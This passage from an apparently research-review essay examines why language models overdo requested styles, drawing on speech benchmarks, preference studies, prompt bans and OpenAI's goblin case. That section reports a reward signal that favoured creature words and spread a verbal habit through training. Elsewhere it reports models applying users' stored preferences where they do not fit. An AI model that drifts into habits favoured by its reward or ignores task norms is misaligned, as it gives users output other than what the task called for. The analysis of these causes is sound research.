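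Attraction also doesn't seem to be specific to chat models. In a test with factual sentences, Liu and Chu found almost the same amount of copying in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The average log-probability per token rose by 2.11 for base Llama 3.1 8B and 2.14 for the tuned version, and the tuned Gemma and Mistral models copied slightly less than their base versions. If over-stylization is much worse after instruction tuning, this kind of copying can't be the main cause. The comparison doesn't cover the pull towards related text, which tuning might affect differently.

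### Whether the prompt asked for the excess

The models may over-stylize because they are following the prompts. PSST's prompts include the words "captivate" and "compelling", and a human speaker who took those words seriously would also try to be livelier than usual. Only two of the six short prompts are neutral. One asks for a tone suited to a speech, and the other tells the model to imagine addressing a crowd.

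Researchers sometimes ask models to make a style obvious. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) had three models write 1.8 million answers to everyday questions, under instructions such as "Show overwhelming joy" and "Use all caps for emphasis". They also told the models, in a general prompt, that the answer "should clearly show the instructed writing style". This suited their purpose of training a program to work out the style instruction from the text. They didn't compare the strength of the style with human writing. If someone did and found that the models' style was stronger, the prompt would be an obvious possible cause.

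The prompt's wording may also have affected the letters. Yoon and colleagues used a prompt stating that stored details "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", with no exception for formal letters. They took this wording from a template that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's memory, so real users may have had the same problem.

But the wording of the prompts can't explain the differences between models. All six PSST models received the same prompts, and GPT-3.5's excess was more than twice any other model's. GPT-3.5 also scored well above political speeches, whose writers presumably also wanted to captivate people. Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and found misapplication rates from 38.5 to 86.5 percent. The wording could still account for the part of the excess that all the models share.

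### An experiment to separate the explanations

Without generating new speeches, anyone with the outputs from PSST could start by scoring those from the two neutral prompts separately from the rest. If the excess almost disappears with the neutral prompts, the wording of the other four is the main cause.

A fuller experiment would give the same source texts to several models and a group of people, with four different briefs:

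- "Turn this text into a speech."
- "Turn this text into a speech that will captivate the audience."
- "Turn this text into a speech. I will save it in a folder called Captivating and Compelling."
- "Turn this text into a speech. Ask the audience exactly two questions."

The excess would be the difference between a model's speeches and those that people wrote from the same brief. The explanations predict different results:

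| Brief | Mechanical execution | Attraction | Prompt wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | An excess, larger in better instruction-followers | Some excess, since "speech" may attract stock phrases | Little or no excess |
| "Captivate" | A larger excess | A larger excess | Stronger style from people and models alike |
| Folder name | Same as plain | More style than plain | Same as plain |
| Two questions | Exactly two | Often more than two | Exactly two |

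The folder name is the clearest test of attraction because it contains the suggestive words without asking for anything. Some people might take it as a hint, and their speeches would show how strong a hint it is. The brief with two questions tests whether a model can control its use of a rhetorical device. If a model writes eight questions under the plain brief but exactly two when told to, it can limit them but misjudges how many a speech needs. This would support the first half of Sun and colleagues' suggestion, that the model doesn't understand public speaking.

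Testing whether models that follow instructions better also have a larger excess requires many models. About 30 would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 reliably. The instruction-following scores should come from the same versions of the models that write the speeches. With fewer models, it would be better to compare versions of a single model, as Yoon and colleagues did with reasoning.

Researchers can also test for attraction by intervening inside an open model. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Liu and Chu roughly halved copying by switching off 2 to 4 percent of these heads, with little loss of accuracy on factual questions, and Niu and colleagues reduced copying in a similar way. Researchers could do the same to Llama 3.1 8B and have it write speeches. If the excess shrinks, attraction is part of the cause. If it doesn't, attraction could still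 be involved, because the earlier researchers identified these heads from the copying of facts, and the pull towards related phrases may depend on others.

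## Tracing the excess to training

Literal instruction-following does not explain why a model keeps adding stylistic devices. A reward signal that favours ever more style could explain it. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and staff then looked at where they came from.

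The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere. The published part of the Nerdy prompt doesn't mention creatures. OpenAI points out that an internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT.

To find the cause, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited.

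That explains the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also produced them without the prompt, when the reward did not apply. Staff tracked both conditions over the course of training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though not necessarily by the same amount. To use invented numbers, mentions might double from 78 to 156 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, and from 1 to 2 without it.

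OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

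The fourth step could carry the habit beyond Nerdy, because the reused answers may serve as examples for different kinds of requests. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 offers some evidence of this, since it contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. In Codex, the company resorted to instructing the model not to mention them.

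This evidence is unusually direct, because outsiders can't inspect a company's reward signals. It still falls short of an experiment, because OpenAI didn't train a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether it would still mention goblins. OpenAI also doesn't report how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. It doesn't explain where the first goblin mentions came from, and it acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1.

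The audit also can't show that the reward was specifically for goblins. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favored that playfulness as a whole. If so, filtering out creature words would remove the symptom people noticed, but the reward would promote some other word instead. Removing the reward signal, as the company did, addresses the problem in either case.

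### How a habit spreads beyond its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the spread of the goblins in two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model on answers that always included the word "Goblin", keeping the same system prompt throughout a training run, and then tested it under other prompts. They did this with 15 different system prompts and with three other behaviours, such as agreeing with a user's wrong solution, which made 120 trained models in all. Their measure of how well a habit stays put is

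narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

If a model mentions goblins in 90 percent of its answers under the training prompt and 20 percent elsewhere, the narrowness is 70 points.

Habits learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while other habits appeared mostly under the prompt they were learned with. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt that elicits something close to that persona would change it, so the habit would appear everywhere. To test this, they measured before training how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. Habits learned under more distant prompts stayed narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

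Under a prompt labelled "Playful", the closest to Nerdy, the share of answers with a goblin was 62 points higher than under other prompts. This means that at most 38 percent of answers under the other prompts had one. ChatGPT's goblins were similarly heavily concentrated in one personality but also appeared outside it.

The order of training matters too. A habit learned under a particular system prompt spread more widely when the model had first learned a habit with no system prompt. The effect was largest when both rounds taught the model to mention goblins, with narrowness falling from 63.5 points to 4.8. That drop is unsurprising because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins by default, so the results for pairs of different habits are better evidence. They suggest that a model that has been through several rounds of training, as commercial models have, may be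 worse at limiting a new habit to the prompt it was learned under.

These models learned from examples rather than a reward, so the experiment tests only the later steps of the feedback loop. It also doesn't make the side effects of training easy to predict. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that when a model is trained to have one trait, much of the change in its other traits doesn't depend on which trait the researchers chose. Training that targeted no particular trait produced changes that correlated at 0.58 with those from fine-tuning on a trait. A developer who sees a model's style change after a new reward therefore needs a comparison model trained without that reward. Goblins are easier to trace to a reward, because hardly any other training would produce them.

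### Chat models and their base versions

Few companies publish an audit of their rewards, but anyone can compare a chat model with its base version if the developer has released both. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 3 at two sizes, and also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts in six genres, including academic articles, podcasts and film scripts. Each model had to continue the first passage with 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers compared the result with the second human passage, using 66 of Biber's grammatical features. Some models refused or gave unusable answers, which left 8,290 texts that all six had continued.

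GPT-4o was among the furthest from the human writers:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "evading Show's heavy blows" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That she won surprised him" | 2.6 times |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "rich and varied" | 1.9 times |
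| Passive with no agent | "the house was sold" | about half |

The tuned Llama models wrote the same dense, noun-heavy prose, while the base versions used these features at close to human rates. A simple classifier could typically tell a tuned model's text from human text 93 to 98 percent of the time. For the base Llama models, it was right only about 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Larger models mostly deviated from human writing in the same ways as smaller ones.

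Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its texts. The tuned version of Llama 3 70B used "camaraderie" 24 times as often. The words the base models overused look more like accidents. The most overused word in the base version of Llama 3 8B was "Deborah", largely because the model repeated the name 308 times in one text.

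The comparison favours the base models, because they learned to continue text, whereas a chat model has to treat the passage as a sample and produce something to match. In the main experiment by Anand and colleagues, base and tuned models continued the same human openings in five genres, but the tuned models received a chat-style request and the base models received plain text. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, flagged 98.5 percent of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2 percent of the base models'. When the researchers gave both versions of three models the same plain text, the tuned version's detection rate was still higher by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The form of the prompt therefore explains part of the gap, but much of it remains.

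Developers mostly need detectors to catch chat models, so a detector may miss what is odd about the style of base models. But Anand and colleagues also measured the longest run of words in each text that matched text in a large collection from before 2023. In all five genres, human texts had the longest matches, followed by base-model texts and then tuned-model texts.

I would not treat any one of these measures as decisive.

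Their results do agree on the direction, though, and so does the Czech benchmark in which a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human prose. But they can't show which part of the tuning is responsible.

### Whether human raters prefer the overused words

The people who rate answers during preference training are an obvious possible source of over-stylization. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the raters' influence in two steps.

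First, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020. The tuned model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, against 4 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51 times, against 0.6. The second increase is more than 8,000 percent, but it depends on only one or two uses of "nuanced" in the 2.3 million words the base model wrote. A more reliable result is that 813 of the 814 words the tuned model used significantly more than the base model were also significantly more common than in the real abstracts.

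Second, they tested whether people prefer texts with these words. The tuned model wrote hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward scored each version by how many of the overused words it contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases, and picked 30 pairs with similar lengths but very different scores. They left out words such as "realm", which readers might recognise as a sign of AI. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South.

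Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time. Under the formula that reward models commonly use, this corresponds to a gap in score of

ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.1

Training can amplify even a gap this small. Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β). A gap of 0.096 therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred version by about 2.6 when β is 0.1, and by about 120 when β is 0.02. A preference too slight for raters to notice in themselves could become a conspicuous habit in the model.

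It is less certain whether the preference is real. The reported significance (p < 0.01) assumes that all 4,039 ratings are independent, but each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and pairs, but its reported p-value is for the rate's difference from zero, not from 50 percent, which is the relevant comparison. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the p-value for the 2.4-point lead over 50 percent is roughly 0.13. When the higher-scoring version in a pair contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 percent of the time.

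The word counts don't show that the raters caused the excess either, because the tuned Llama had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that both stages can make a model's answers less varied. They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a version from after each stage of training, and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The reasoning version lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and almost nothing afterwards. The ordinary chat version lost 38 percent in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 percentage points in preference training. The two versions went through the same kinds of training with different data, so the stage at which a model loses variety depends on what is in the data.

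In story-writing, the answers' wording became more varied even as their meaning converged, so variety of meaning is not the same as style. The same published versions of Olmo 3 would still suit a study of speeches. If the excess over human speakers first appeared in the version produced by supervised fine-tuning, raters' preferences could not have been its only source.

An even more direct test would be to give a reward model versions of the same speech with two, four, eight and sixteen rhetorical questions and see whether the score keeps rising past the number human speakers use.

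### The argument that tuning makes no difference

Mahapatra reaches the opposite conclusion, that the "AI voice" arises before models learn to follow instructions. The evidence is an *amplification ratio*, calculated for each of the paper's 24 stylistic features:

amplification ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in the human corpus

A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as people do, and a ratio of 3 means three times as often. These are the average ratios for the four models tested in both versions:

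| Model | Base | Tuned | Change (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138 | 0.46 |

Four pairs are too few to establish that tuning makes things worse, let alone that it has no effect. The average rose in three of them, which would happen by chance about a third of the time. Mahapatra concludes that tuning has no effect because none of the changes is statistically significant, but the test did not find even a thirteenfold increase in OLMo significant, so it would miss almost any effect.

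The averages depend on one or two rare features. OLMo's tuned version used headings about 2,100 times as often as its human corpus, which contains almost none, and that ratio alone accounts for 87 of the 104.6 points in its average. Headings are about 800 times as common in the other human corpus, which served as the reference for most of the models. Measured against that corpus, OLMo's ratio for headings would be about 2.6. The phrase "delve into" accounts for more than half of the base score of Llama 3.1 8B, the only model whose average fell.

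The human corpus is general, while all 15 prompts ask for expository essays on subjects such as remote work or cryptocurrency, and this mismatch adds to the problem. Mahapatra partly includes this in the explanation, arguing that chat models mostly receive requests for explanatory writing and that a heading or numbered list, once begun, makes more of the same likely. This is plausible, but it describes a difference between genres as much as one between models and people. Separating the two would require human essays on the same subjects.

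One result suggests that tuning does not explain all of the excess. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" 178 times as often as the human corpus, before any rater had seen its answers. The human rate is tiny, at roughly 18 uses in 30 million tokens, but a base model can evidently have mannerisms of its own. The lack of a clear link with model size fits either view.

### A penalty for being too predictable

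Mahapatra also proposes a remedy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and is low when one token is almost certain. The proposal is to reward high entropy during the first stage of training:

loss = prediction error − λ × entropy

Training lowers the loss, so a larger λ pushes the model harder towards less predictable text. Four versions of Pythia, a small model with 410 million parameters, gave these results:

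| λ | Average amplification ratio | Perplexity | Share of distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.803 |

Mahapatra recommends a λ of 5 because it combines a ratio fairly close to 1 with the most varied text. But that setting makes the model far worse at predicting human text. A perplexity of 48 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token of a human text as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely ones. At the recommended setting, perplexity is 787. Mahapatra interprets this as greater diversity, not lower quality, but reports no test in which people read the output. Random words would also score very well on distinct sequences. A λ of 0.1 brought the average closer to 1 and barely raised perplexity, so it looks like the better choice on these figures.

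Even the improvement at the recommended setting is doubtful. The paper's ratios for the 24 individual features average about 1.09 without the penalty and 0.64 with it, which would make the penalised model the less human of the two. An average near 1 can also hide large errors in both directions. The penalised model used "robust" 4.6 times as often as people did and never used parentheses.

The experiment is of little use to someone whose chatbot overdoes a style. The unpenalised Pythia had an average ratio below 1, so it had no general excess to correct, and none of the four versions was later instruction-tuned.

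### Requested style and default style

The goblin case is the only evidence here about a style that someone had asked for by name. The medical abstracts, the expository essays and the continuations in the detector study show how models write by default. The study by Reinhart and colleagues falls in between, because it gave models a sample of the style and told them to match it. But the models mostly failed to match it, for example by filling a podcast transcript with abstract nouns, which is different from exaggerating the style of podcasts.

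If the only cause were the dense default style carrying over into speeches, they would come out too dry, but the speeches in PSST do not. Such carryover can explain a stray "tapestry" in a speech, but not a surplus of rhetorical questions. The cause of that surplus must operate when a user requests a style, and the best candidate so far is a reward for following style instructions, like the one for Nerdy.

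It is unknown how many models have been trained with such rewards, since companies rarely describe them. Measurements of the models' output could partly make up for this, but *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found few comparable ones in its October 2026 review of the evidence on eight developers' current models. Much of the evidence it found on the newest releases was individual users' impressions, and some of the most favourable came from people who had given the model special writing instructions.

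## Telling the model not to overdo it

The simplest remedy to try is a *cautionary prompt*, a style instruction that also tells the model not to overdo the style. Sun and colleagues wrote five of these "enhanced" prompts, as they call them, for PSST and gave them to the same six models as the short prompts. One of the short prompts asks for "a compelling speech that would resonate with your audience". The enhanced prompts are several sentences long and include warnings such as "avoiding over-stylization" and "without over-stylizing the presentation".

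### How much of the excess went away

The enhanced prompts usually reduced the excess over TED talks, but by very different proportions. The share they removed is

share removed = (short-prompt score − enhanced-prompt score) / (short-prompt score − TED score)

For interactivity, GPT-3.5 scored 69.24 with the short prompts and 64.27 with the enhanced ones, while TED talks scored 41.11. The share removed is therefore 4.97 / 28.13, or about 18 percent. These are the shares for 800-token texts, in percent, where a negative number means that the excess grew:

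| Model | Interactivity | Vividness | Emotionality | Orality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28 | 49 | 55 | −4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 37 | 59 | 44 | −50 |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 | 48 | 22 | −44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26 | 45 | 43 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61 | 99.6 | 96 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 0.3 |

With the enhanced prompts, Llama 3 70B matched TED talks on vividness and emotionality and came within 3 points of them on interactivity. The percentages exaggerate how much less GPT-3.5 responded, because it had much more excess to remove. On the three dimensions other than orality, Llama 3 70B's scores fell by 4.2 to 5.7 points and GPT-3.5's by 3.3 to 5.0. The enhanced prompts seem to have taken a few points off wherever a model started, and Llama 3 70B reached a human level partly because it was already close.

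The results also vary with text length. Llama 3 70B lost 56 percent of its excess vividness in 400-token texts and 85 percent in 1,200-token texts, so the near-perfect figure at 800 tokens may be partly due to chance. In the longest texts, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on vividness, emotionality and orality under the enhanced prompts than under the short ones.

Orality rose in all three Llama 2 models at 800 tokens. The 13B model's score went from 65.5 to 72.4, compared with 51.5 for TED talks. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since orality rose in eight of the nine combinations of Llama 2 model and text length.

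The most likely reason is that all five enhanced prompts include instructions to make the text vivid, express opinions and emotions, and add features of spoken language. One also includes an instruction to use filler words "sparingly". The short prompts mention none of these things. Because the enhanced prompts combine instructions for more style with instructions for restraint, comparing them with the short prompts can't show what the warning did on its own.

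Two other changes could explain some of the improvement. Most of the enhanced prompts drop words such as "compelling" and "attractive", and all of them tell the model to keep the content of the source. A speech that keeps more facts has less room for appeals and comparisons. All six models did keep more, with accuracy on the questions about the source rising by 2 to 7 percentage points. Someone would have to delete only the warning from each enhanced prompt and score the new speeches to isolate its effect.

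### Whether naming a device makes it more likely

A warning could also backfire. People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one anyway, and mentioning a word in a prompt can make a model more likely to use it, even when nobody has asked for it. If this also happens when the prompt forbids something, telling a model "don't use rhetorical questions" might make it use more of them.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models a topic, the instruction "do not mention X" and up to 1,024 tokens of filler text. They measured the probability of X as the next word. They report that the forbidden word became more likely in most of the models, especially when the filler was about the same topic.

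However, their baseline was the word's probability after the longest fillers, so the result may only mean that a word is more likely soon after it appears in the prompt than much later. That would probably be true even without "do not". Several of the models, such as GPT-2, are also base models, so there was little reason to expect them to obey a ban. GPT-OSS-20B, a recent instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, showed little or no such effect.

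Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, looked at what a chat model writes. Qwen2.5 7B had to answer 2,500 prompts with a single word, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use the obvious one. Rana fitted a curve to the results:

chance of using the forbidden word = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76p))

Here p is the word's probability without the ban. A word the model would otherwise use 90 percent of the time still has a 39 percent chance of appearing when the prompt forbids it.

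The ban usually worked. The forbidden word had an average probability of about 49 percent without the ban and appeared in about 23 percent of the answers with it. But naming the word raised its probability for about one prompt in six (27 percent of the prompts where the ban failed and 13 percent of those where it worked).

For words that had a probability below 20 percent to begin with, Rana's figures imply that the ban made them very slightly more likely on average. Users are therefore better off forbidding only the devices that a model overuses. If they forbid every known AI mannerism, the model might use a few that it would otherwise have avoided.

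Rana's results also rule out a popular explanation for these failures, that the model concentrates on the forbidden word and overlooks the "Do not" before it. The model paid more attention to the word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of the failures, but also in 93 percent of the successes.

Single-word answers are a harsh test because the model has no good alternative to "Paris", whereas a speech can make a point in many ways. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used more open-ended tasks, such as describing an arctic environment. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the concept in question in 10 percent of its texts when the prompt left it out, and in none when the prompt included a ban such as "Do not mention white bear". However, the researchers say they excluded texts containing the banned concept from their analyses of the bans. If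 they did this before counting, zero was the only possible result.

Texts written under a ban were also closer in meaning to the banned concept, on average, than texts whose prompts never mentioned it, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When the prompt said not to mention self-harm, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

Rana suggests describing a forbidden word instead of naming it, but didn't test this. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested something similar, with bans on descriptions such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The meaning drifted just as much as when the prompt named the animal, so there is no sign yet that describing the word works better.

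None of these experiments tested a stylistic device. A ban on rhetorical questions may well reduce them, but if devices behave like concepts, the model could use a close substitute, such as "Imagine a world where". Anyone who tries a ban should check for substitutes as well as the device itself.

OpenAI also used a ban as a stopgap for the goblins in Codex. Gizmodo found the instruction in a file that OpenAI had posted online. It includes the words "Never talk about goblins" and makes an exception for creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI doesn't report how well the ban worked, but it did publish a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, so users could run the same tasks with and without them and compare how often creatures are mentioned.

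### Leaving a style out or using less of it

Yoon and colleagues had more success with a caution that doesn't name any device. In BenchPreS, their test of formal letters by models that know a user's taste for jokes or emojis, they added two sentences to the prompt. One reads "Only include preferences that are appropriate for the given task", and the other tells the model to suppress any that would break the norms of the task. They tried this on four leading models:

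| Model | Misapplication, before (%) | Misapplication, after (%) | Appropriate application, before (%) | Appropriate application, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 12.8 | 88.7 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 87.6 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 14.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 21.5 | 87.3 | 86.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of the four models to the best, dropping from about 2.9 unsuitable preferences per letter to about 0.4. All four models still used nearly as many of the suitable preferences as before. Gemini could evidently identify the preferences that didn't belong in a formal letter, but it mostly left them out only when the prompt instructed it to.

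The two added sentences removed 85 percent of Gemini's misapplied preferences, while PSST's enhanced prompts never removed more than 18 percent of GPT-3.5's excess at this length. "Leave this out here" may be easier to follow than "use this sparingly". Using rhetorical questions sparingly requires a rough estimate of how many a speech usually has, while leaving out emojis requires no such estimate.

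But the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this. Gemini 3 Pro is several generations newer than GPT-3.5, and PSST's scores reflect partial reductions in a style, while BenchPreS's don't. Both experiments also had exceptions. DeepSeek V3.2 still applied two in five of the unsuitable preferences, and Llama 3 70B moderated its vividness and emotionality very well.

A fair comparison would have one recent model and a few people write speeches from the same source texts, half with the instruction "Don't ask the audience any questions" and half with "Ask the audience questions sparingly". If the model leaves out questions as reliably as the people do under the first instruction, but its speeches contain eight questions to their three under the second, then using questions sparingly is harder for the model than leaving them out.

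### Asking for a particular strength

Telling a model to use a style "sparingly" is a request for a certain degree of that style. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models can produce ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, of anger, happiness, formality, conciseness and ease of understanding. The prompts describe each level with a phrase instead of its number. The phrases for anger start at "serenely peaceful" and rise through "slightly irritated" and past "extremely enraged".

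For conciseness, the researchers counted words. For the other traits, GPT-4 read pairs of replies and chose the one with more of the trait. Zhou and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which a lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance of winning a comparison. If a model had perfect control, its ratings would rise in equal steps:

target rating for level c = lowest rating + (c / 9) × (highest rating − lowest rating)

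If the ratings ran from 900 to 2,100, for example, a reply at level 3 should score 1,300. The main measure of error is the average distance from these targets.

The researchers tried 20 phrases for each trait and kept the ten that worked best for each model. With these, GPT-4 had the smallest average error of the six models, but two of the three Llama 2 models did better on happiness. The average errors of the three Llama 2 models hardly differ, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models may have worse control.

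The phrases don't transfer well. When the researchers used the same ordinary adverbs for every trait, such as "a little bit", "somewhat" and "very", GPT-4's error was about two to nine times as large, depending on the trait. Phrases that suited other models also made GPT-4 less accurate. The best phrase for level 3 of formality was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama 2 70B. So if "slightly playful" gives the right tone in one model, a user can't assume it will in another.

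The scale also has no connection to human writing. Zhou and colleagues chose the top and bottom of each range themselves after reading sample texts. A model could hit all ten targets and still sound much angrier than a person who is "slightly irritated".

Later work has found that control gets worse when a prompt specifies two traits. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three open models for five levels of traits such as humour and formality. GPT-4.1 compared the results in pairs to rank them, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation with the requested order. These are the average correlations for humour in stories:

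| Model | Humour only | Humour, with a random level of persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.88 |

This may be another reason for the mixed results of PSST's enhanced prompts, which combine instructions for interactivity, vividness, emotion and spoken language. A user who wants less of one device might do better with a prompt about that device alone.

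These correlations again reflect only the order of the texts, so a model that wrote two jokes where people write none, and twenty where they write five, could still get a perfect score.

A prompt can also set the strength of a trait with a number, such as "formality: 2/7". *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares this with steering, which strengthens or weakens a trait while the model generates the text. On 29 of 35 dimensions, the strength of the trait, as judged by another model, changed more per step with steering than with numbers in the prompt. A bigger change isn't necessarily a more accurate one, though, and people who use an ordinary chat app can't apply steering. Steering also doesn't always have the advantage, since Zhou and colleagues had found prompts about as good as a different method of altering the model's internal activity.

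### Wordings to try

The tested wordings mostly come from other tasks or older models, and some of the most promising ones have no published test.

| Wording | Tested? |
|---|---|
| "Only include preferences that are appropriate for the given task" | Yes, together with a similar sentence. It worked well for Yoon and colleagues, but on stored preferences in formal letters. |
| "Avoid over-stylization" | Partly. Sun and colleagues tested similar warnings inside longer prompts, on models that are now old. |
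| "Use filler words sparingly" | Partly. A similar phrase is in one of the five enhanced prompts, which has no separate score. |
| "Do not mention goblins" | Yes, for words and concepts. No, for devices such as rhetorical questions. |
| "Reply in a slightly formal style" | Yes. The effect of "slightly" depends on the model and the trait. |
| "Formality: 2/7" | Yes. It usually had a weaker effect than steering. |
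| "Turn this text into a speech", without words such as "captivating" | No. PSST includes two neutral prompts but doesn't score them separately. |
| "Ask the audience at most two questions and use at most one metaphor" | No. |
| "Explain this in plain sentences, as you would to a colleague" | No. It follows Rana's suggestion to say what to do instead of naming what to avoid. |
| "Use a rhetorical device only where a human speaker would on this occasion" | No. It adapts the wording from the formal letters to speeches. |

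Making the request neutral is the easiest place to start, because it only means deleting a few words. A numerical limit is the easiest instruction to check, since anyone can count the questions in a speech. Two speeches from the same prompt can differ a good deal, so it is best to change one phrase at a time and try each version on several texts. The count should include likely substitutes, such as "let us" and "imagine", because the model may use them in place of questions.

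## Using examples, selection and retraining

If a cautionary prompt doesn't tone a model down enough, users can try other remedies that take more work. They can show the model samples of human writing, or generate several drafts and keep the best. Someone with access to the model's weights can also adjust its internal activity or train it further. Most tests of these methods measure how well a model imitates a style or reaches a target. Very few compare the result with human writing to see whether the model still overdoes the style.

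### Writing samples

The easiest of these remedies is to paste some human writing into the prompt. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me If You Can?* with emails, blogs, news articles and Reddit posts by 400 ordinary people. GPT-4.1 first summarized some of each person's texts. A model then received a summary and five other texts by the same person, and had to write a full text from the summary in that person's style. For comparison, some models also worked from the summary alone.

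The main measure is an attribution score. A classifier trained on the authors' real writing ranks the candidates by how likely each is to have written the new text. An imitation succeeds if the right author is among the top five, and the score is the percentage that succeed. These are the scores for GPT-4o:

| Texts | Guessing | Summary only | Summary and five samples | Authors' real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
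| Enron emails | 3.3 | 28.6 | 59.7 | 79.8 |
| Reddit posts | 5.0 | 18.8 | 27.1 | 89.7 |
| Blogs | 5.0 | 17.2 | 39.4 | 95.5 |

The summary alone gives better results than guessing because people often write about the same subjects. For news articles, GPT-4o scored 83.9 without any samples, probably because each journalist covers a particular field. The gain from adding samples is therefore more informative than the final score. It was 31 points for emails but only 8 for Reddit posts, and some of the email gain may come from names and sign-offs.

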